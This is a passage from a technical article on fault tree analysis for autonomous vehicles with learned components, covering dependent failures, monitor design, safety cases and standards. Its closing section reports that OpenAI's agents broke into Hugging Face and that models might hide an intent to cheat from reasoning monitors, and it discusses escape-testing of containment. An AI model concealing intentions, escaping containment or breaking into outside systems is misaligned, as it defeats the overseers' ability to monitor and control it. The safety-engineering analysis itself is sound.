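Averaging the error rates before calculating the tree makes both results about a third too low. Splitting also accounts for the negated event, because the monitor's chance of raising the alarm falls from 98% by day to 70% at night as its chance of staying silent rises.

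Road conditions can vary in the same way. If a following vehicle is too close on 11% of demands by day and 1% at night, the average is still 10%. But the accident probability falls to 0.0068, because most of the detector's misses happen at night, when a following vehicle is rarely too close.

The remaining assumption, that the components fail independently within each condition, may still be badly wrong. Splitting accounts for the covariance between their average error rates across conditions, but not for the covariance within a condition. For the camera and lidar detectors in the previous section, splitting by distance accounted for only about a quarter of the excess joint misses. A finer split accounts for more but needs more data. Dividing demands by light, rain and distance, with two levels of each, already makes eight groups, some of which will contain few obstacles. If the joint failure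 rate within a group is still higher than the product of the components' individual rates, the analyst should use the measured joint rate for that group.

### When every input has its own difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee in effect take this splitting to its limit, where each input is a condition of its own. They imagine a population of all the programs that developers might write for a task. The difficulty θ(x) of an input x is the share of those programs that fail on it. Two programs drawn separately from the population fail independently on any given input, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

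P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product that independence would give. The variance is never negative, so multiplying failure rates can underestimate the joint failure rate of an average pair but never overestimate it. Eckhardt and Lee prove that programs developed in this way fail independently only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult.

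*Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this work, gives a small example with five possible inputs and four possible programs:

| Input | How often it occurs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.3 |

The average program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.0000336, but they do so with probability 0.0037, about 110 times as often. Programs fail only on the rare difficult inputs, so when one fails, another is more likely to fail too.

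For a learned component, the population consists of the networks that a training process could produce with different random starting weights or data. According to the review, engineers probably cannot estimate θ(x) for ordinary software, because that would require many separately written programs. Training twenty small networks takes much less work, so engineers can sometimes estimate the difficulty of each test input directly. But the formula describes an average pair, and the pair in the vehicle may be better or worse. Once engineers have chosen the two networks, a joint test of them is better evidence.

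Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the covariance formula from the previous section applies, with θA and θB in place of the two error rates. A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose one of the two detectors uses a camera and misses half of all obstacles in fog, while the other uses lidar and misses half of all very dark objects. Each condition affects a different 1% of demands, and each detector misses about 0.5% of everything else. Both still have a miss rate of 0.01, but they miss the same obstacle with probability 0.000075, which is less than the product of their miss rates, 0.0001.

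Such an advantage is easily lost. If both detectors also always miss something that makes up 0.1% of demands, the joint rate is at least 0.001. The review finds no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. It also warns that when three programs vote and two must be right, a more diverse design can be less reliable than a uniform one, even though the individual programs are equally reliable.

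*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* applies Littlewood and Miller's model to deep networks. It gives three conditions under which diverse design choices reduce common failures: the choices are logically unrelated, their typical failures have different causes, and none of the methods is better than the others. It also concludes that different difficulty functions make failures negatively correlated. That conclusion is too strong, because two different functions can both be high for foggy images.

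Recent tests suggest that this is the usual case. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 programs that AI agents wrote using different combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. In a million tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the model or programming language evidently did not make the difficult inputs easy.

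### Conditional probabilities in the calculation

If engineers have measured how often two components fail together, the analyst can use those figures without naming a cause. Andrews and Tolo's dynamic and dependent tree theory does this with a binary decision diagram. The analyst first groups events that depend on each other, so that each group is independent of the rest of the tree. A separate model of each group gives the probability of every combination of its events. The program then adds up the probabilities of the paths through the diagram as usual, but where a path contains several events from one group, it uses their joint probability.

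Their example is a cooling system with two pumps that share a load. When one pump fails, the failure rate of the other rises from 2 per 100,000 hours to 5 per 1,000 hours. Each pump has a 0.00214 probability of being out of action. The probability that both are out is 0.00171, about 370 times the product of their individual probabilities. The system fails with probability 0.00209, but multiplying the pump probabilities as if they were independent would give only about half that.

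The joint probabilities for the pumps come from a model of failures and repairs. For learned components, they can come from a joint test. In the vehicle example, the group consists of A and V, and the joint test in the previous section gives the probabilities of all four combinations. The path for a collision with the obstacle uses 0.04, the probability that both components fail, and the path for a rear-end collision uses 0.01, the probability that only the detector fails. Negated events need no separate treatment, and because the four probabilities add up to one, no probability is assigned to impossible combinations.

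In a large tree, the analyst should enter the joint probabilities before discarding any cut sets. Yan and Andrews, in *Fault Tree Culling in the Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D2T2) Framework*, shortened the cooling system's list from 34 cut sets to four, which made the result 2.46% too low. One of the four, in which both pumps and a valve fail, has a probability of 0.00096. If they had treated the pumps as independent, they would have calculated about 0.0000026, which is below their cut-off of 0.00009, and the program would have discarded a cut set that accounts for nearly half of the risk.

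A Bayesian network is more flexible. It is a graph in which each event has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the events that directly influence it. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe how to convert a fault tree into one. Gates become tables of zeros and ones, and a shared condition becomes a node with an arrow to each component it affects. Components can also have more than two states, so the vehicle's monitor could be silent, late or on time, which the original tree cannot express.

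An analyst can also use the network to reason backwards from a failure to the conditions in which it occurred. In the day and night example, 10% of demands but 62.5% of the detector's misses occur at night. The probability that the monitor is silent after a miss is therefore 0.625·0.3 + 0.375·0.02 = 19.5%, which matches the earlier direct count.

Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, converts a fault tree for object detection failures into a Bayesian network. Given a failure, the probability of adverse weather is about 46% and that of a partly hidden object is about 59%. Dai identifies these as the most significant contributors, but that conclusion also depends on how common the conditions are when detection succeeds. If the weather were also adverse in 46% of successful detections, it would have no statistical connection with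 the failures.

Ruijters and Stoelinga report that some networks represent common causes by giving a gate an extra chance of failing, even when not enough of its inputs have failed. They object that this makes the cause less explicit. It can also make the tree inconsistent when the tree contains negated events. For example, suppose event A has a probability of 0.05. Raising the probability of the gate for A·V to 0.04, while leaving A·(not V) at the independent value of 0.035, gives A a total probability of 0.075.

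Engineers have to measure these figures again whenever either component changes. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated automated driving and found that further training of the learned controller could make its monitor less effective. The vehicle as a whole could become less safe even when the controller's own behaviour became safer. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off for ordinary programs, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

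### A monitor that may be perfect

In one design, an analyst can multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider this design, in which a complex channel is backed up by one so simple that it may contain no faults. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, while the secondary one is hard-wired and does not depend on software.

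Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument runs as follows:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect channel never fails. The simple channel must therefore be imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.
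3. Whether the simple channel is perfect is a fixed fact about its design. Once pA is known, this fact gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail on a particular demand.
4. The probability of system failure is therefore at most pA·pB.

The third step would not work with two failure probabilities, because one channel's failure suggests that the demand is difficult and that the other channel is therefore more likely to fail. The first channel's failure does not affect whether the other channel's design is perfect.

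In practice, nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and doubts about them may be linked. A misunderstanding of the safety requirements, for instance, could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for all such common faults and use

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C)·pA·pB

with the assessors' average estimates of pA and pB. With C at 1 in 100,000, pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 100, the result is about 2 in 100,000. Half of this is C, so improving either channel could not reduce the figure by more than half. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, offer an alternative that does not assume the assessors' doubts are independent. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident of the same for pB can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below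 1 in 100 million. Their rule is to multiply the claims and add the doubts.

Common faults of this kind do happen. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The control computer that the system had rated healthier could not send commands to the pumps. A separate component monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one mistaken idea about how to judge a computer's health.

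A learned monitor rarely qualifies as a possibly perfect channel. The invented monitor misses 30% of obstacles, so it is certainly imperfect and pB = 1. The bound on A·V is then pA, or 0.05, the same as if nothing were known about the dependence. A single failure in the final assurance tests refutes a claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel. A monitor that has passed every test has a stronger case, but a proof of perfection needs an exact statement of what the monitor must do, and nobody has one for "recognise every obstacle". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists the difficulty of fully verifying a learned guard among the reasons to doubt a monitored design, and suggests using only verifiable algorithms in guards. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*,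 extend the approach to "quasi-perfect" channels, but even a monitor with a 1% error rate is far from quasi-perfect.

A better candidate would be a short program that stops the vehicle whenever a radar echo is closer than the vehicle's stopping distance. Engineers could plausibly prove that the program does this, but C would still have to include radar failures and obstacles that reflect no signal.

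Such a monitor makes the negated event matter more. If it is perfect at raising alarms, V never occurs and "not V" is certain, so F becomes A·T. Suppose pB is 0.01 and C is negligible. The bound for collisions with the obstacle is then 0.05·0.01·0.5 = 0.00025, but the bound for rear-end collisions is 0.005, twenty times as large. The product argument covers only the monitor's failure to act. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for unnecessary actions, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that overzealous guards can make the wider system unsafe. For the vehicle, the analyst also has to include alarms that are correct but dangerous in traffic.

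### When the dependence is unknown

Without joint tests or a credible list of causes, an analyst can only bound the joint miss probability using the Fréchet limits, which are 0 and 0.01 for the two detectors.

When the tree contains a negated event, the analyst should treat the dependence as one unknown quantity and use it in both branches. If v is again the probability that the vehicle's monitor is silent after a miss, the accident probability is 0.005 + 0.02·v, which lies between 0.005 and 0.025. Adding separate upper limits for the hull's two cut sets gave 0.03, which is a valid upper limit but higher than necessary, because it combines a monitor that is silent after every miss with one that always raises the alarm. On the road where only 5% of obstacles are in the vehicle's path, the accident probability is 0.005 − 0.0025·v, so the worst case there is a monitor that catches every miss,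 not complete dependence.

The three methods that need no joint calculation give very different answers for the two detectors:

| Method | Probability that both miss | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit event for fog that blinds both on 0.2% of demands | 0.00206 | Engineers know how often the fog occurs and that it nearly always blinds both, and tests show little other dependence |
| Beta factor of 0.1 | 0.00108 | Joint tests of these two detectors, in the same mix of conditions, support a share of 10% |
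| Limits for unknown dependence | 0 to 0.01 | The individual miss rates are right for the conditions of use |

With a target of 0.0015, the system would pass if the calculation used the beta factor and fail if it used the explicit event, although each detector's miss rate is the same in both. Only the limits hold without any evidence about joint failures, and the upper limit is a hundred times the product of the miss rates.

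Analysts sometimes enter the causes they know about and treat all remaining failures as independent. The limits for the two detectors show that this is a large assumption. Knowing about the fog raises the lower limit from 0 to 0.002 but leaves the upper limit at 0.01, because the detectors' other errors might also occur on the same obstacles.

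## Using the result in a safety argument

A probability in a safety case is part of a claim, which has to name the event, the demand and the conditions. For the invented vehicle, the claim could be: "For each obstacle in or beside the lane on this route, on dry roads and at up to 40 km/h, the probability that this version of the vehicle has an accident is below 0.028."

Suppose the evidence is the joint test of 10,000 obstacles, in which the detector missed 500 and both components missed 400. If P is 0.5 and T is 0.1, the probabilities of the hull's cut sets add up to 0.5·0.04 + 0.1·0.05 = 0.025. No regulator would accept a vehicle this dangerous, but the argument has the same form at lower rates.

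### What has to be true

The claim depends on four others:

- The tree includes every kind of accident that the top event covers.
- Every simplification of the tree can only have raised the calculated probability.
- Test results support the joint probabilities as well as the separate error rates.
- The vehicle in service has the same components as in the tests and meets the same mix of conditions.

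Evidence that the tree is complete can come from a hazard study, from records of accidents and near misses, and from a second team that draws its own tree. The National Academies recommend a similar check for safety requirements, treating agreement between independent teams as a sign that the requirements are valid. Two teams can still make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. A single accident that fits no branch shows that the tree is incomplete. The vehicle's tree, for example, assumes that a gentle stop is harmless. If one gentle stop in a hundred led to a rear-end collision, the total would rise by 0.95·0.01 = 0.0095 to 0.0345.

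To show that the simplifications overestimate the probability of the top event, the analyst needs the original tree with its NOT gates, a list of the events removed from it, and the program's settings. The claim would not hold if a cut-off discarded cut sets or if a branch beneath a NOT gate was simplified.

The hull also happens to protect against a flaw in the vehicle's original tree, which counts a late alarm as silence. The original tree treats silence as harmless when the obstacle is beside the lane and another vehicle is close behind, but a late alarm in that state could still cause a hard stop and a collision. The hull counts that state as an accident, so its bound holds, while an "exact" calculation from the original tree could be up to 0.002 too low.

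The evidence for the joint probabilities is the count of joint failures, with an allowance for chance. The one-sided 95% upper limits are about 0.0432 for a joint miss and 0.0536 for a miss by the detector, and we can be at least 90% confident that both hold. Using these limits raises the total to 0.0270, which is still below the target. But if the 10,000 obstacles include so many near-repeats that they carry only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, the total becomes 0.0312 and the claim fails. The calculation also treats P and T as exact, though in practice they would be uncertain.

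Checking that use matches testing requires logs of the conditions on the route, a record of component versions, and monitoring in service. The National Academies point out that a system may rely on a learned component to recognise when it has left its intended conditions, and that this component also makes errors. Suppose 5% of obstacles appear in fog, where nobody has tested the vehicle, and its fog detector misses a fifth of them. About 1% of demands then occur in undetected fog. In the worst case, all of these end in accidents, and the total is 0.99·0.025 + 0.01, or about 0.035.

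The 0.003 margin between the estimate and the target has to cover all of these doubts. Statistical uncertainty takes up 0.002, which leaves 0.001 for untested conditions and missing branches together. One untested demand in a thousand would be enough to use that up. A safety case that judges each doubt small on its own may count the same margin several times.

Doubts about the claims also add up. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four claims, their confidence that all four are true may be as low as 80%.

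### From component tests to system targets

Dong and colleagues connect the two levels by working both down from the top and up from the bottom. At the top, someone must decide how safe the whole system has to be. French railway law, for example, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and a British principle requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. For their underwater vehicle, they suggest using the performance of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but there may be too few records to set a numerical target.

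The analyst then tries out different component failure probabilities in the fault tree until the top event meets the target at a practical cost. If a component falls short, engineers retrain it and assess it again. Suppose the next version of the invented vehicle has to stay at or below 0.01 accidents per obstacle. The sum over the hull's cut sets gives the condition

0.5·P(A·V) + 0.1·P(A) ≤ 0.01

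| Obstacles the detector misses | Share of those on which the monitor may stay silent |
|---|---|
| 2% | 80% |
| 3% | 47% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | None |

The monitor's target applies only to obstacles the detector misses, and it depends on how good the detector is. At a miss rate of 10%, even a perfect monitor would leave no margin, because the hull counts a rear-end collision whenever the detector misses an obstacle and another vehicle is close behind.

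Dong and colleagues start from the other end and estimate the classifier's error probability with the weighted average described earlier. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and assume that each has a single correct answer, but many cells contain no labelled data. For those cells, they treat the network's own majority answer as correct, so a region where the network is consistently wrong would look free of errors. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if such regions exist. They also address only classification and leave the timing of detections for later work, but timing is part of the definition of event A for the invented vehicle.

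Paterson and colleagues cover the component's development in more detail. Their method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a pattern for the corresponding part of the safety case.

A detector for stop signs illustrates the method. The analyst first decides how many missed signs per thousand miles would be tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and divides that by the number of signs in the same distance. With invented figures, a limit of one missed sign in 100,000 miles and 500 signs per thousand miles would allow one miss in 50,000 signs. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the analyst then works out how many frames the vehicle needs for a safe stop. In the example, the detector has to find the sign in 95% of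 the frames taken within 80 metres of it.

Engineers can overlook dependence between frames when they convert a requirement on signs into one on frames. If they pool the frames from all signs, a detector that never recognises one sign in twenty and always recognises the others also scores 95%, but it would miss 2,500 times as many signs as the example's invented limit allows. The example also limits false detections to 1% of frames. At ten frames a second, that permits 360 an hour, so safety depends on how the rest of the vehicle filters them.

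Paterson and colleagues turn the requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, a standard measure that combines missed objects, false detections and position errors. A developer can use this score to accept or reject a network, but it cannot go into a fault tree because it is not a probability. The raw error rate from verification cannot go in either, because AMLAS verification data contain, by design, a higher proportion of difficult cases than the vehicle would normally meet. The analyst has to weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

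Neither method includes an argument that the fault tree is right. AMLAS explicitly assumes that the system safety process has given the component the correct requirements, and Dong and colleagues leave their claim that the tree is sufficient largely undeveloped. AMLAS also produces a separate safety case for each component, whereas the 20% in the table applies to the detector and monitor together. One solution is to require the monitor to stay silent on at most 20% of the obstacles that this version of the detector misses, and to repeat the test whenever either component changes. Compressing a network to fit a vehicle's computer counts as a change, and Paterson and colleagues rerun the verification on the new hardware after this step.

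### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can find signs of many mistakes in the fault tree analysis of a machine-learned component without repeating the whole analysis.

| Mistake | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| The analyst left out negation while drawing the tree | No version of the tree has a NOT gate, although a safeguard can cause harm by working |
| The program treated negated gates as certain | A listed cut set would prevent the accident, like b·c in Jung's example |
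| The analyst simplified a branch beneath a NOT gate | An accident that can plainly happen has a probability of zero |
| The program discarded too many cut sets | The total rises noticeably when the reviewer lowers the cut-off |
| The analyst multiplied error rates | The joint figure is exactly the product of the separate ones, such as 0.015 beside 0.05 and 0.3 |
| The analyst averaged over different conditions | Each component has one error rate for both day and night |
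| The event and its figure refer to different demands | The event concerns an obstacle, but the test report counts images |
| The analyst guessed the share of common failures | The beta factor is a round number with no count of joint failures behind it |
| The analyst used an upper bound where a high figure is not cautious | A hull probability appears in a subtraction, as a divisor, or in a claim about how often a safeguard works |
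| The analyst turned a bound on probability into an accident rate | The result is per hour, but nobody has counted the demands per hour |
| The evidence is out of date | The software version or route in the test report differs from the one in the claim |

Some of these signs can have an innocent explanation. For instance, two components might really be independent, but then the joint test should show it.

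The reviewer should also recalculate at least one figure from its published inputs. For a network that classifies points on a square, Dong and colleagues report a mean error probability of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. Their formula for the bound adds 1.96 standard deviations to the mean. A variance of 0.000004 gives a standard deviation of 0.002 and a bound of about 0.0088, nearly twice the published value. The published bound matches the formula only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation, so at least one of the published variance and bound is wrong.

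### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with hazards from malfunctions. Its part on safety analyses, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), contains requirements for safety analyses and for the analysis of dependent failures. An informative annex provides a framework for identifying dependent failures, but only as guidance. Dai describes fault tree analysis as a widely used method under the standard. The 2018 edition is still current, but ISO is revising it and closed the comment period on a working draft in March 2026.

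The standard explicitly excludes "nominal performance", or how well a system does its job when nothing has malfunctioned. A detector that overlooks a pedestrian in the dark has usually not malfunctioned. Such errors come under ISO 21448 (2022), which covers hazards from the limits of a system's intended function. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) explains that ISO 21448 requires quantitative acceptance criteria for each safety goal, with validation targets that engineers can allocate to subsystems such as perception. According to Dai, ISO 21448 does not prescribe specific tools or quantitative methods. A developer therefore needs a numerical target but can choose how to show that the vehicle meets it.

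A single cut set could contain events that fall under different standards. Suppose the detector misses an obstacle in the dark while a broken cable disables the monitor. The miss falls under ISO 21448 and the broken cable under ISO 26262. If separate teams each analyse only the events under their own standard, both may leave out the combination. The rear-end collision is also easy to overlook in an analysis of malfunctions, because the monitor causes it by working as designed.

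ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), directly addresses learned components and focuses mainly on machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. The document covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient AI outputs as well as by errors in the system. It describes properties that developers can use to argue that the risk is not unreasonable. In a summary of the draft, ISO lists data quality, architectural measures, verification and the evidence for a safety argument among the draft's subjects.

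IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics, and ISO 26262 is its adaptation for road vehicles. The second edition, from 2010, is still current. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. The draft has more to offer on both dependence and learned software:

- IEC has added requirements on common-cause failures in an annex to Part 2, and IEC (2025) classes that annex as normative, meaning binding. In Part 6, IEC (2025) keeps the material on probabilistic methods as guidance.
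- IEC has clarified how the standard applies to artificial intelligence, which it sorts into "software technology classes". According to the draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard would apply to class I as it stands, but to class II only together with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class I is, roughly, software that existing safety methods can already handle.

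UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products whose third edition dates from 2023, is built around the safety case, according to the National Academies. A fault tree can supply part of the reasoning behind a claim, and the four supporting claims above fit this format well.

A team can follow these standards and still get the joint probabilities wrong. For example, it could analyse shared power supplies and wiring carefully, but multiply the error rates of two networks as if they were independent when both process images of the same dark road.

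### The dispute over numbers

Safety engineers disagree about whether a learned component should have a failure probability in a fault tree. Dong and colleagues think it should, because learned components appear to behave unpredictably and, they argue, only probabilistic claims can capture this uncertainty. Numbers also let engineers divide a system target among components, as in the table of miss rates, which is impossible if the requirement is only that each component be "sufficiently reliable".

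Another argument for assigning probabilities is that doing so exposes assumptions. A tree without probabilities lists the cut set {A, V, P} whether or not the detector and monitor fail independently. Once the analyst has to enter a probability for A·V, a reviewer can ask where it came from.

The opposing argument is that these probabilities are unstable. Burton defines a measured failure rate as the share of test inputs on which the system breaks its safety conditions. This equals the failure rate in use only if the test inputs occur in the same proportions as they do in use, and nobody can know those proportions perfectly for something as complex as automated driving. Burton therefore regards every measured rate as an approximation. The National Academies go further and conclude that learned components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use, because their statistical basis gives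 too little weight to rare events and nobody can guarantee that they will perform equally well in all operating conditions.

Supporters of quantified fault trees can answer that an unstable failure rate is a reason to give separate figures for separate conditions. For instance, calculating the tree separately for day and night shows how much an increase in night driving would affect the result. Omitting the figures would not reduce the risk, and anyone who approves the vehicle accepts some accident rate, even if nobody has written it down.

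The fault tree result supports a safety argument only for conditions that somebody has thought of. The National Academies explain that engineers estimate how well a system recognises unfamiliar objects by testing it on a sample of them, but cannot check before deployment whether that sample resembles what the system will meet.

Critics also object that many accidents come from interactions between parts that all work. Paterson and colleagues argue that safety is a property of the whole system, and criticise the tendency to ask whether a technology is safe instead of whether the system around it is. In their example, the developers of an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis found a hazard during deployment that their original analysis had missed. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on the map it produced. A fault tree that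 listed wrong classification as the learned component's only failure would have treated this output as a success.

Defenders can reply that a tree can represent an interaction once someone has found it, such as the vehicle's A·(not V)·T, which a tree that allowed only failures could not have expressed precisely. A safety argument in words would also have missed the problem with the tissue map. The critics' best answer is that such gaps are harder to notice when the result is a number than when it is in words. A figure of 0.025 looks like the probability of an accident, but it is the probability of only the accidents somebody has listed. It can also lead analysts to work on whatever the tree measures, such as the monitor's silence, instead of looking for missing branches.

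The critics are right that no calculation can establish completeness. Their argument about unstable rates is weaker for learned components, because these fail often enough for a wrong figure to show up quickly. If the hypothetical vehicle's accident probability were really below 0.028, engineers would expect fewer than 28 accidents in a realistic simulation of 1,000 independent obstacles. Fifty accidents would be far more than chance could plausibly explain, and engineers would have to reject the claim. They could not test a claim that the vehicle is "sufficiently reliable" in this way. The critics' case is much stronger for a target of one in a billion, because no practical test could refute a claim to have met it.

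Burton takes a position between the two. He keeps the quantitative criteria but thinks measured failure rates will typically be too weak to support them alone, so he adds evidence about why the network fails and how well the surrounding system catches its errors. The same principle suits a fault tree, where the joint probability is more credible on a new route if we know that darkness causes most of the joint misses.

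### Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

Developers of general-purpose AI models have begun to use safety cases too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes them as a new part of the company's process. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI groups its protections into four layers, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alert.

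In a fault tree, the failures of separate layers of protection are the inputs to an AND gate. Suppose each of two layers stops 99% of a model's harmful actions. If they fail independently, one harmful action in 10,000 gets past both. But if half of the actions that get past one layer also get past the other, one in 200 gets past both, which is fifty times as many.

OpenAI's own account suggests that alignment and monitoring could fail from a shared cause. Its monitors work better when a model states its intentions in its written reasoning, so a model that had learned to hide an intention to cheat would be misaligned and also harder to catch. OpenAI no longer relies on isolated test environments alone to contain its most capable models, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It now has teams of its strongest models try to escape the containment.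 An escape would reveal a weakness, but the success rate should not be used as a probability in the fault tree, because models told to escape behave differently from models doing ordinary work.

OpenAI depends more on isolation and monitoring during training, while alignment and system-level controls matter more in deployment. A joint failure rate for these layers at one stage therefore does not automatically apply to the next, even if the model is the same.

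Negated events can arise here as well. For example, a monitor might correctly detect a suspicious action and halt an agent while it is moving a company's records to a new database. If the halt leaves half of the records in each database, the monitor has caused damage by working correctly. A tree that contains only safeguard failures would omit this case, as it would omit the vehicle's rear-end collision.
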